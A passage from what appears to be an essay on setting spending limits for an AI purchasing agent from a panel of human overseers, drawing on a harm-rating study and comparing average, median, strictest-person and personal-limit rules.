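The content of a request mattered much more than who judged it. Features such as crime, self-harm or harm to children explained 27% of the variation in ratings. Raters' personal traits explained 2%, or 7% when combinations of traits were included. These figures are low partly because most of the variation was between requests. Raters who had experienced more online abuse or used social media more gave higher ratings, while raters who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones.

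Traits also changed how much weight people gave to particular harms. Political affiliation, for instance, slightly changed how strongly harm to children affected a rating. Two people can therefore be equally strict on average and still disagree about a specific case, which a single severity value per person can't capture. An overseer's limit for groceries may likewise be a poor guide to their limit for electronics.

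The study supports asking each person directly. The researchers gave GPT-5 ratings of 100 requests as examples and had it predict a person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.5 points on average when the examples showed that person's own ratings, and by 25.6 when they showed the group's average ratings. But people rated how harmful each request was and gave no accept-or-reject answer, so the study doesn't show where anyone's boundary lies.

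### When nobody holds the average view

Suppose half of the overseers have a boundary at $8 and the other half at $512. The average on the doubling scale is $64. With the boundary set there, the first half would reject almost every $64 purchase, and the second half would have to answer needless questions about purchases between $64 and $512.

Pooling the answers can hide the split. The combined rejection rate is 49% at $32, 50% at $64 and 51% at $128, so a staircase that put each question to a different person could stop anywhere on this flat stretch. Fitting one response curve would make people look very inconsistent, although each person has a sharp boundary. Asking each person a few questions and estimating their boundaries separately would reveal the two groups.

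A split may also mean that people understood the question differently. If some take "reject" to mean the agent should have asked first, and others take it to mean the agent should never buy the item, they may not disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks can't detect this, since people can apply their own reading consistently. Asking a few people from each group to explain an answer is a better test.

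If the disagreement is real, someone has to choose a rule. The table applies four rules to a panel of ten, before and after two people change their minds.

| Rule | Four people at $8, six at $512 | Six people at $8, four at $512 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | $97 | $42 |
| Median | $512 | $8 |
| Strictest person | $8 | $8 |
| Personal limits | $8 or $512 | $8 or $512 |

The case for the median is that it follows the majority and is hard to manipulate. If one person whose boundary is $8 claimed it was $1, the first panel's average would fall from $97 to $79, but its median would stay at $512. The median works well when boundaries cluster around the middle. In a split group, though, two people can move it by six doublings, and it ignores a minority's objections, however strong. Pandita and Homan similarly criticize plurality votes for hiding minority views.

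Using the strictest person's boundary makes sense when a purchase needs everyone's consent, as with some joint accounts, or when a mistake would be serious and permanent. But the limit falls as the panel grows. With boundaries centered at $64 and v at 1.5, the limit would typically be about $13 for ten people, $5 for 80 and $2 for 1,000. One careless or unusual person could also set the limit for everyone. The 10th percentile is less extreme and stays at about $17 for any panel size.

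Separate limits for groups are reasonable when the groups have different responsibilities, such as a finance team and a sales team. They are harder to justify for demographic groups, because personal traits explained little in *PluriHarms*. Group membership would have to explain three-quarters of the variance between people's boundaries to halve the standard deviation within each group. Smaller groups also give less precise averages. Dividing the 80-person panel into five groups of 16 would raise the error in each group's average to about 0.39 doublings, if people varied as much within groups as they did overall.

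Personal limits avoid the conflict. They are the natural choice when each person's agent spends that person's own money, because people have the authority to set different limits and those limits don't bind anyone else. About 20 judgments from each person would be enough for a rough limit, and the group's results could be used to choose the first question.

A shared budget is harder because each purchase affects everyone. Personal boundaries still help. The agent can buy freely below the strictest one and, above it, ask only the people who would probably object. The group then only has to decide what happens when one of them says no.
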